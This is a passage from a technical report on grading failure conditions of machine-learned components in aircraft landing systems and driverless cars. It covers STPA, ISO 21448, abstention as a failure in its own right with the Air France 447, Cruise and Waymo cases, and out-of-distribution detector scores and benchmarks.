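| Omission | Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Omission | Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Commission | The system detects a runway where there is none | Minor | – |
| Too early | Guidance starts before the aircraft is close enough for it to be reliable | – | – |
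| Too late | The runway is in view, but tracking starts late | – | – |
| Wrong value | Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong value | Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |

The assessment has a failure category for late tracking but none for guidance that starts too early. Analysts can find this gap by going through the guidewords, then decide whether to grade early guidance separately or group it with wrong values.

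"Wrong value" is the broadest category, and analysts have to say how wrong a value must be to count as a failure. Daedalean and the FAA count guidance as incorrect if the error exceeds the performance requirement or if the reported uncertainty is too small to explain the error. A three-metre error might meet the requirement and still count as a failure if the system claimed to be accurate to ten centimetres.

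Paul and colleagues use an even shorter list, with only loss and undetected malfunction for each function. In their system, a filter should block images unlike the training data. If it does, the network gives no output, which contributes to a loss of steering data. If the filter lets an unfamiliar image through and the network gets it wrong, the steering data is misleading. These two entries cover an unlimited number of images, and Paul and colleagues grade both as catastrophic when they affect the combined output of all the networks.

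Guidewords can't help with an output the analysts forgot, such as messages from a landing computer that might flood a shared data link and disrupt other equipment. Analysts also need to know the correct output. For a closed runway, the requirements have to state whether the network should report the position or withhold it.

### Assuming the output could be anything

If analysts can't predict which wrong outputs a component will produce, they can assume that it may produce any of them, at the worst moment, and grade the worst credible effect. Let *C* be the set of conditions in which the aircraft may operate, *Y* the set of outputs that the component can pass on, and *S*(*c*, *y*) the severity of output *y* in condition *c*. The grade is then

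$$S_{\text{worst}} = \max_{c \in C,\; y \in Y} S(c,y).$$

The networks in the runway alignment system output only two numbers, the aircraft's sideways position and its heading. The formula doesn't include the camera image, so an analyst doesn't have to list the possible images. For example, the analyst can suppose that the aircraft is ten metres right of the centreline but the networks put it ten metres left, so the controls steer it further right. The analyst can then work out whether the aircraft would leave the runway.

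A wrong driving plan is much harder to assess. If a plan consists of 50 future positions with just ten options for each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans. The failure mode "wrong value" covers both a plan that brakes slightly late and one that steers into oncoming traffic. Free text is even harder to assess, because its effect depends on what the reader does with it. Analysts can still assign the worst grade, but nearly every component with such outputs would get the same grade, so they would learn little from it.

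Errors can also persist from one image to the next. If a network gets 20 per cent of images wrong, as Dario and colleagues' did, and each error is independent of the last, the probability of ten errors in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if a smear on the lens causes the error, the tenth image may be wrong for the same reason as the first. Software that averages the position over several images would remove much of the random error but not the error from the smear.

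Several channels can also make the same mistake. Paul and colleagues propose three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If all three make the same error, they agree, and this rule doesn't trigger a warning. The network in the study was trained on images from mornings, afternoons, overcast days and nights, yet its average squared error was four to six times larger at night than in the other conditions. If all three channels use this network, they all become less accurate at night.

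Analysts can deal with lasting and shared errors by assuming that the wrong output continues for the whole approach and affects every network trained on similar data. The severity class then doesn't depend on the errors being independent. Under a less pessimistic option from EASA, applicants who rely on redundant components check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

The word "credible" is harder to apply to a learned component. Engineers normally dismiss an output as not credible because they know how the equipment fails, but they lack that knowledge here. Good test results can't rule out a particular output on an image unlike those in the test. If analysts can't dismiss any output, every learned component connected to the controls could need the strictest assurance level, level A. Even a network meant to adjust the radio-guided position by a metre or two would need it, because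 the network might report a position a kilometre away.

### Analysing the action instead of the output

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is one way to handle rich outputs. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whereas older methods look for chains of component failures. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and then look for control actions, such as a command to climb, that could lead to a hazard.

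*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four ways each control action could be dangerous: not taking it, taking it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for the wrong length of time. Analysts don't try to establish causes at this stage.

Failing to give the command to abandon a landing and climb away could be fatal if the aircraft is heading for the ground short of the runway. Giving it unnecessarily could be dangerous if another aircraft is crossing above or fuel is almost gone. The command could also come too late for the aircraft to clear an obstacle, or end before the aircraft has reached a safe height. These failures are the same whether a neural network, a conventional program or a pilot decides to climb.

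The same approach makes free text more manageable. An AI model that advises aircraft mechanics could produce an endless variety of wrong instructions, but a mechanic can act on them in only a limited number of ways, such as fitting the wrong part, leaving a bolt loose or returning an unsafe aircraft to service. Analysts can grade these actions without reading every possible instruction. The list may still be long, since the frontier AI analysis found several unsafe versions of each control action.

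STPA can also uncover accidents in which nothing has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) cites unsafe interactions between working components as a reason to use it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the environment and the state of the system can make an action unsafe even when every component works. For example, the camera can report the position accurately and the autopilot can follow it precisely, yet the aircraft lands on a closed runway where people may be working.

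After identifying the unsafe actions, analysts look for scenarios that explain them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides these into cases where the controller issues an unsafe command and those where the system doesn't receive or carry out a command properly. Many of these scenarios involve a flawed process model, the controller's representation of what it controls. For instance, an autopilot may fail to climb because its process model has the wrong position for the aircraft.

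Nobody can show that this list of scenarios is complete, so STPA can still miss causes. But if analysts miss a cause, they will still have listed the unsafe action it leads to and can add a safeguard against that action. *RL-STPA* points out that STPA's steps map easily onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for control behaviour that a neural network has learned.

### Limiting what an output can do

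Designers can also make the worst case less bad. Suppose conventional software starts with the position from the radio beams and lets the camera move it sideways by at most two metres:

$$p_{\text{used}} = p_{\text{radio}} + \operatorname{clip}(p_{\text{camera}} - p_{\text{radio}},\, -2,\, 2).$$

The clip function replaces any value below −2 with −2 and any value above 2 with 2. Even if the network reports a position a kilometre away, the result moves by only two metres. Because the software sets the limit, analysts no longer have to judge which of the network's errors are credible. They have to assess the reliability of the limiting software instead, which is a more familiar problem.

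This protection also limits how much the camera can help. If the radio position is wrong by 20 metres and the camera is right, the camera can correct only a tenth of the error, and a tighter limit would make it even less useful.

The choice of limit also affects which errors are caught. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* includes a check for large jumps in the position estimate. This check would catch a sudden leap to another runway, but it would miss an error that grows by one metre per second, even though that error would reach 80 metres over an 80-second approach. Analysts could rely on the jump check to prevent sudden errors but would need another limit for gradual ones.

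A simpler program could reject any driving plan that leaves the lane or gets too close to another vehicle. For maintenance advice, designers could restrict the AI model to choosing from 20 approved instructions. Analysts could then consider the effect of giving each one at the wrong time, which is far less work than analysing free text.

### What may be missing from the list

Analysts who can grade the effects still need some idea of how many causes they have missed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, offers a way to think about this. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies two sources of these hazards, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into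 dangerous behaviour.

Under ISO 21448, developers divide scenarios into four areas, which also work for the runway camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear-day approach like those in the training data | An approach in fog that hides the runway edges |
| Unknown | An unforeseen image that the network gets right | An unforeseen image that leads to wrong guidance |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the novel part of the standard. Developers search for such scenarios to try to reduce how many remain. When they find one, they can change the system so that the scenario is no longer hazardous, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. For example, a team that had not considered camera noise could use Dario and colleagues'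 test results to move it from unknown to known.

The unknown hazardous area differs from the set of out-of-distribution inputs. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe situations. That is a reasonable first approximation, but a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and developers may already know of a scenario their data lack, such as parallel runways when a network is trained only on single runways.

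The areas also don't measure risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it. A thousand scenarios that each occur once in a billion hours will together occur about once in a million hours. A single scenario that occurs once in 10,000 hours is a hundred times as frequent. Developers who find only the thousand rarer scenarios make the area much smaller but, if all the scenarios are equally harmful, remove little of the risk.

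Developers therefore evaluate the known scenarios directly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, follows this pattern. Validation looks for unknown hazardous scenarios, and the last step estimates how likely the system is to meet any that remain.

ISO 21448 gives only limited help with that estimate. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard often uses the term "hazardous behaviour" but never defines it. Two teams could therefore disagree about which scenarios are hazardous.

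I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 test approaches by what, if anything, went wrong, and five kinds of problem turn up exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next approach brings a new kind of problem is 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. The test approaches must be representative of those in service, and the estimate doesn't measure how severe the new problem would be.

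An unforeseen failure often has an effect that analysts have already graded. A car that brakes hard for no reason is a familiar hazard, even if nobody foresaw that a shadow would trigger the braking. But analysts can also miss an effect. Daedalean and the FAA grade unannounced wrong guidance as major because they expect the pilot to notice it by looking outside. If pilots trusted the guidance so much that they stopped checking the runway, the same wrong guidance could belong in a higher class.

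ISO 21448 allows for this kind of discovery. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers must define a process for monitoring vehicles in service before release, and may have to reconsider the risk if a new hazard appears or one of their assumptions stops being true.

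## Abstention and degraded operation as failures in their own right

When the runway camera withholds a position because an image looks strange, it avoids giving a misleading one, but the aircraft loses its guidance. That loss is a failure condition with its own effects on the crew and passengers, so analysts have to grade its severity even if the designers planned it.

### Lost guidance and wrong guidance

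Aviation analysts usually grade the loss of a function separately from wrong output that nobody notices. Daedalean and the FAA grade an announced loss of guidance as less severe than unannounced wrong guidance, because after an announced loss the crew know they need another source of information and the autopilot can stop using the missing one. If the guidance is wrong and no warning appears, both keep acting on it, and by the time somebody notices, there may be too little height or time left to recover.

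BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation authority's account of the loss of Air France flight 447, also describes the crash of a Birgenair Boeing 757 in February 1996. Something, probably insects, had blocked one of the plane's Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings give the airspeed. During the climb, the captain's display wrongly showed 350 knots. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced thrust, both of which slow an aircraft down. The crew then received simultaneous warnings that they were flying too fast and too slowly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

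An autopilot that disconnected as soon as the two pilots' airspeed readings differed would not have raised the nose, but the crew would still have had to fly by hand and work out which reading was right. Abstention likewise replaces some cases of wrong guidance with cases of lost guidance.

The aviation limits allow a major failure condition to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so designers can accept many abstentions to prevent one fatal error. But abstaining only helps if losing the guidance is less harmful than following the error, and which is worse can change during a single flight.

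The abstention also has to reach everything that uses the output. If the network stops reporting runway corners but the tracking software keeps sending the last good position, the autopilot follows that old position as if it were new, and the loss of output becomes wrong guidance again.

A crew that knows its instruments are wrong can still rely on a bad substitute. In October 1996, an Aeroperu 757 took off with adhesive tape over its static pressure sensors, which help to measure speed and altitude. The pilots relied on the altitude an air traffic controller gave them, without realising that the controller's figure came from the aircraft itself. They flew for about 30 minutes before hitting the sea.

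### Four outcomes on one flight

Suppose an airliner's autopilot follows the camera all the way to the ground in good weather, with two pilots watching. This goes beyond the design domain described earlier, which ends 280 metres before the runway. If the network abstains, the autopilot switches to the radio beams. If that switch fails, the pilots have to take over.

At 140 knots on a three-degree descent, the aircraft is about 80 seconds from touchdown at 1,000 feet and only a few seconds from it at 30 feet. The grades below are illustrative.

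| Outcome | Cruise | 1,000 feet | 30 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | No safety effect | Minor | Major |
| Needless abstention | No safety effect | Minor | Major |
| Missed detection | No safety effect | Major | Catastrophic |
| Abstention whose fallback fails | Minor | Major | Catastrophic |

In cruise, nothing uses the camera's output, so most entries in the column are harmless. If the crew learn during cruise that neither the camera nor the radio guidance works, they have the extra work of planning a different approach or choosing another airport, but they have plenty of time to do it.

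Correct and needless abstentions get the same severity grades because they have the same immediate effect. In both cases the guidance disappears, and nobody on board can tell whether the discarded position was right. A correct abstention prevents a missed detection, but the severity class doesn't record that benefit. It appears only when analysts work out how often each outcome occurs.

A correct abstention may even be harder to cope with than a needless one. If low sun ahead of the aircraft makes the image unusable, it may also dazzle the pilots, who are part of the fallback. During a needless abstention, the pilots are more likely to be able to see the runway clearly.

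Needless abstentions can still do harm by teaching crews to ignore the warning. BEA found that in earlier airspeed incidents on Airbus aircraft, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. A stall is a loss of lift that happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The warnings were often brief, and turbulence could set them off. A runway camera that regularly abstained on clear days could also teach pilots to ignore it, and the grade for a correct abstention would then be based on a response that pilots no longer made.

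A missed detection at 1,000 feet is graded major on the assumption that the pilots will notice the error. If they don't, the aircraft will still be following the erroneous output at 30 feet, where the grade is catastrophic. An announced abstention doesn't get worse in this way, because the crew can start responding immediately.

A failed fallback at 1,000 feet is major because the pilots can still take over and climb away. At 30 feet, there is probably no time for a second fallback. The table is stricter here than Daedalean and the FAA, who grade any announced loss of guidance as minor. Their grade is reasonable if the fallback works or the crew have time to act, but it is much harder to defend a few seconds before touchdown.

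A function needs the assurance level for its worst failure condition, so the last column determines the landing system's level. Designers can remove that column by limiting when the camera may be used, for example by requiring the pilots to land by hand from 200 feet, about 16 seconds before touchdown. The pilots would then have some chance of correcting the worst remaining condition, but the system could no longer make automatic landings.

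### What the system falls back to

After a failure, a fail-safe system moves to a state in which it can do no harm, which often means stopping. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies the brakes. Aviation uses the term more broadly, because an aircraft can't stop in the air. The FAA's fail-safe techniques are meant to prevent failures from becoming catastrophic while the aircraft keeps flying.

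A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. For example, a fail-operational automatic landing system can finish the landing after one of its channels fails. A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the landing to the crew. If a landing system has no other source of guidance when its camera abstains, it is fail-passive at best.

SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. A car parked in a side street and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can therefore both count, although the second is much more likely to be hit.

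"Minimal" means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which can still be high. To choose the best place to stop, the system needs information about its surroundings, and it may be abstaining because it lacks that information.

### Air France 447: the automation stopped and the aircraft flew on

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, and the computers detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. No learned component was involved, but the system abstained and then made a planned move to a simpler mode.

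The copilot who was flying took over and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The false speeds lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand display, so the original fault had ended long before the crash.

Before the accident, Airbus classified a sudden, inconsistent drop in the speed readings as major. This classification depended on crews being trained in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines reported 16 incidents in cruise to Airbus that ice or water in the probes could explain. Each time, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed and kept the classification. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA confirmed that it also still considered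 these events major.

The 16 incidents were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. If one such event in ten led to a crash, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of getting through 16 without one:

$$(1 - 0.1)^{16} \approx 0.19.$$

If a condition occurs at the major limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and causes a crash one time in ten, it causes crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

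The training that the grade relied on didn't match the event. Air France pilots practised the procedure at low altitude, in a simulator exercise that produced no system messages. They told investigators that they expected the failure during the exercise and felt little or no surprise. The two copilots on flight 447 had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand or use the procedure at high altitude. They faced the failure at night, in turbulence, with a series of messages appearing on the cockpit display.

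The messages shown to the crew listed what had stopped working, but none indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Both copilots noticed that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the procedure for that problem. The investigators considered the copilots' initial surprise a normal reaction for any crew.

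The stall warning also abstained without alerting the crew. Whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings could become valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, he appears to have responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The aircraft was probably beyond recovery by then, but the crew couldn't distinguish "no stall" from "no valid reading", and other systems can have the same design fault. A runway camera, for example, needs different signals for "no runway in view" and "position withheld".

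The failure was classified as major on the assumption that crews would first control the flight path, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that the accident on flight 447 did not bear this out. Losing control of the flight path also made the fault harder to diagnose, so both defences failed together. The classification depended partly on a prediction about crew behaviour, and BEA found that no method existed for checking whether a training programme made that prediction true. Other crews had coped with the loss of airspeed readings, so the accident doesn't show that every such loss deserves a more severe classification.

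Responsibility for the crash is still in dispute. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeal court reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and pointed out that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

Handing over to a person therefore works only if that person is ready. Readiness depends partly on the time available, but also on practice and a clear explanation of what has happened. The crew of flight 447 lacked the last two, although they had over four minutes, far more than the 80 seconds left at 1,000 feet in the landing example. An analyst who relies on pilots to take over from the runway camera should ask whether they have recently flown this kind of approach by hand, whether the warning makes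 clear what to do, and whether they can do it when surprised.

### Cruise: a car that should have stayed still

A car can stop, which seems to give it an easier fallback, but the fallback manoeuvre can itself put people in danger. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over while she was still pinned between the wheels (Fortune, 2024).

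Cruise published findings from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to the findings, a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet (six metres) during its pull-over manoeuvre. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated why the taxi moved again and identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

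Pulling over is often sensible after a light collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, the fallback worked properly but in the wrong situation, so a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk caused serious harm. This case belongs in the last row of the landing table, even though the car could still steer and brake.

Cruise's fallback also depended on the perception system that had just made a mistake. Collisions are unusual and can leave objects touching the car or hidden underneath it, so perception is likely to be less reliable than in normal driving. Designers shouldn't assume that a fallback that needs an accurate picture of the surroundings will still have one after something has gone wrong.

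Exposure figures for ordinary driving would also understate the risk of this fallback, because a car pulls over like this after collisions and faults, when there is much more likely to be an injured person nearby.

A stricter rule, such as "after any contact with a person, stop and wait for help", would have prevented the dragging if the software had recognised the contact. A rule to stop after every unexplained event would not require the software to recognise contact, but it would leave many more cars standing in the road, and someone would have to attend to each one.

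### Waymo: too many cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity. Videos showed driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

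Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also ask for confirmation before crossing. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they made so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. In some cases, cars waited for delayed answers and added to the congestion.

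Each request was a cautious, temporary form of abstention. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment and found them effective in smaller power cuts. The problem was the number of requests. Suppose ten people answer them, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, then after 20 minutes

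$$\text{backlog} = (30 - 20) \times 20 = 200 \text{ cars}, \qquad \text{wait} = \frac{200}{20} = 10 \text{ minutes}.$$

These numbers are invented, and a real backlog would grow less steadily because waiting cars make fewer new requests. But they show how a team with four times the capacity it normally needs can still fall far behind. Even if the people answering are well trained and alert, none of them is available to the car at the back of the queue.

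Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. The parked cars no longer blocked the traffic lanes. Whether stopping helped or caused problems depended on where the cars stopped and for how long.

The company's account doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but not how often a car abstained or how many requests came from cars that would have crossed safely without an answer.

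Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce needless abstention, but a car that asks for help less often has fewer chances to have a mistake corrected. The change deals mainly with power cuts, so a flood, a mobile network failure or an unusual street event could still make many cars ask for help at once.

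### One event, many abstentions

A car that waits at a junction for ten minutes with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance, so an analyst assessing one vehicle might reasonably rate the failure as low severity. If 200 cars do this in the same part of a city, they can delay ambulances and fire engines, and the harm may be far more than 200 times as great.

Robotaxis can also block each other, as happened during the power cut, according to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which could be difficult for a company whose remote assistance treats each car as independent.

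The failure rate of a single car doesn't show how often many cars will halt at once. Suppose two cities each have 1,000 robotaxis, and every car is halted for 0.1 per cent of the time. An assessment of one car would give the same result in both cities. In the first, faults occur independently, so on average one car is halted at any moment, and ten at once would be extremely rare. In the second, every car works perfectly except for one hour in every 1,000, when they all halt together.

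Learned components make the second pattern more likely, because every vehicle in a fleet may run a copy of the same network. Unlike a worn connector, which affects one car, an unfamiliar sight affects every car that encounters it, even if all the cars' detectors are working correctly. A power cut, snowfall or change in road markings can expose hundreds of cars to such a sight within an hour.

The runway camera could have the same problem at a busy airport. Suppose workers repaint a runway overnight with markings unlike anything in the training data. The network may then abstain on every arriving aircraft that uses it. If the radio beams are working, all the aircraft can follow them, since one more receiver doesn't slow down the others. But if the fallback is to climb away and try again, the aircraft have to share the same airspace and controllers. One abandoned landing is routine, but ten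 in a row could leave several aircraft circling while their fuel runs low.

Analysts can grade the severity of simultaneous abstentions by defining the failure condition for the airport or city instead of the single vehicle, for example as "more than five aircraft abandon their landings within ten minutes". The aircraft makers know which aircraft share a network and are likely to abstain together, but only the airport's controllers can tell analysts how many abandoned landings it can handle at once.

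## How well systems recognise inputs outside their training

An analyst can grade the severity of missed detections and needless abstentions without knowing how often they happen, but needs their frequency to check them against a probability limit. That frequency depends on how well the detector separates sound outputs from unsound ones.

### When it pays to abstain

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the best rule for abstaining in the 1950s. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an abstention costs *a* and a wrong answer costs *w*. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it costs *w*(1 − *p*) on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

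$$w(1-p) > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-\frac{a}{w}.$$

An analyst could use the aviation probability limits to weigh a missed detection against an abstention. In the landing example, a missed detection at 1,000 feet is major and an abstention is minor, and the limits for those classes differ by a factor of 100. The network should then give a position only if it is at least 99 per cent likely to be right. At 30 feet, a missed detection is catastrophic and an abstention is major, so the factor is 10,000 and the threshold rises to 99.99 per cent. A single threshold for the whole approach would be too strict at the start or too lenient at the end.

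Chow's rule needs the true value of *p*, and a network provides only an estimate. The estimate may be good for images like the training data, but there is no reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

Selective prediction is the general name for letting a model abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains, then

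$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid g(x)=1).$$

Suppose engineers test a runway network on 1,000 images and it gets 200 wrong. They sort the images by the network's confidence and make it abstain on the least confident fifth, then on the least confident two fifths, and so on. These results are invented:

| Coverage | Wrong answers let through (missed detections) | Correct answers withheld (needless abstentions) | Selective risk |
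|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 18 | 218 | 3% |
| 40% | 6 | 406 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2 | 602 | 1% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives a risk-coverage curve. The first cut discards 140 errors and 60 correct answers, while the last discards four errors and 196 correct answers. Two errors remain among the 200 images on which the network is most confident, and any confidence threshold high enough to remove them would also remove nearly everything else.

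The curve holds only for the mix of images in the test. If many images in service show two parallel runways and the network gives wrong outputs for them with high confidence, the same threshold will give a much higher selective risk.

### How detectors produce a score

Most detectors give each input a score, and the system abstains if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The main types of detector differ in how they compute the score.

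The simplest ones use the network's output. A classifier calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the detector takes the largest as the network's confidence. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3 per cent, and so do logits of 3 and −2, although the second image matches both classes much less strongly. The energy score keeps this information. If *z<sub>c</sub>* is the logit for class *c*, the score is

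$$s(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)},$$

which is about 10 for the first image and 3 for the second. (The energy itself is this number with a minus sign.) An unfamiliar image can still produce one very high logit, and then neither score will flag it.

Another family measures how far an image lies from the training data. Just before its output, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers run the training images through the network, record their features, and calculate the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features *h*(*x*), the Mahalanobis distance is

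$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the training data in units of normal variation. If one feature typically varies by ten units in the training data and another by one, a change of five units counts as 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second, provided the two are uncorrelated. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images, or draw boxes around the training features and flag anything outside them.

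Misclassified training images make such boxes too large. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* fitted the boxes with and without these images. With the images left out, the detector caught 77 per cent of network errors on average, up from 75 per cent, and the share of its alarms that were justified did not fall. The gain is small, but leaving the images out takes almost no extra work.

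Feature distance can miss differences that are irrelevant to the network's task, because training shapes the features for that task. If the only category is "runway", training does not reward the network for detecting the painted cross that marks a closed runway, so a closed runway may have nearly the same features as an open one.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, often started from different random values. The detector measures how much their answers differ. If five networks place the aircraft between 1.0 and 1.3 metres right of the centreline, the system uses the average, but if their answers range from four metres left to six metres right, it abstains. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, such as identifying the wrong runway, which the detector would miss.

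Reconstruction detectors compress an image and rebuild it, on the assumption that a decoder trained on familiar images will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Sämann and Gross attached such a decoder to a network that labels road scenes and trained both on 2,392 simulated images of driving at dawn. They tested the detector on 1,775 other dawn images and 13,921 images of different seasons, weather and light. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably for single images, but averaging over 50 images separated them completely.

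At five images per second, collecting 50 images takes ten seconds. That may be fast enough to notice nightfall, but an airliner 280 metres from the runway reaches it in about four seconds. Averaging also hides brief problems, since a second runway in view for one second affects only five of the 50 images. The score was also a poor guide to errors. Among the unfamiliar images, those the decoder rebuilt better were labelled slightly worse on average.

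The last family of methods needs no learning. Software compares altitude, speed, position or brightness with declared limits and raises an alarm if any is out of range. Engineers can inspect and test these rules in the usual way, but the rules cover only the parameters their designers thought to include.

Some monitors predict the main network's accuracy rather than how unusual an image is. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add haze and blur in many combinations to clear photographs of road signs. They measure the sign reader's accuracy on each degraded set, then train a second network, the monitor, to predict which accuracy band an image belongs to. Above 70 per cent accuracy, the car drives normally. Between 40 and 70 per cent, it limits its speed to allow more time to look at each sign. Below 40 per cent, it hands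 over control or stops. This makes graceful degradation an explicit part of the design. However, the monitor is also a learned component, trained only on the kinds of degradation its designers simulated.

### What AUROC and FPR@95 measure

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Changing the threshold so that the detector misses fewer unfamiliar images also makes it wrongly flag more familiar ones, so researchers need a way to compare detectors across thresholds.

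The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and perfect detection gives 100 per cent. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many at which a system would abstain too often to be useful.

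The false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. "Positive" here means familiar, and a lower FPR@95 is better. At this threshold, the detector abstains on 5 per cent of familiar images.

These counts only roughly match missed detections and needless abstentions as defined for the landing system, because they don't depend on whether the network's answer was right. Accepting an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly is harmless but counts as a false positive, and rejecting a familiar image that the network gets wrong is useful but counts against the detector. They match better when the unfamiliar images show new classes of object, since the network can't name those correctly.

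FPR@95 also does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector has an FPR@95 of 65 per cent. It misses 65 of the 100 unfamiliar images and catches 35. It also rejects 5 per cent of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495, so only about one in 15 rejected images is unfamiliar.

### How benchmark results depend on the images

Detectors do well when unfamiliar images are very different from the training data, and much worse when they are similar. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division between near-OOD sets, which contain unseen classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far-OOD sets, which differ substantially in content or style.

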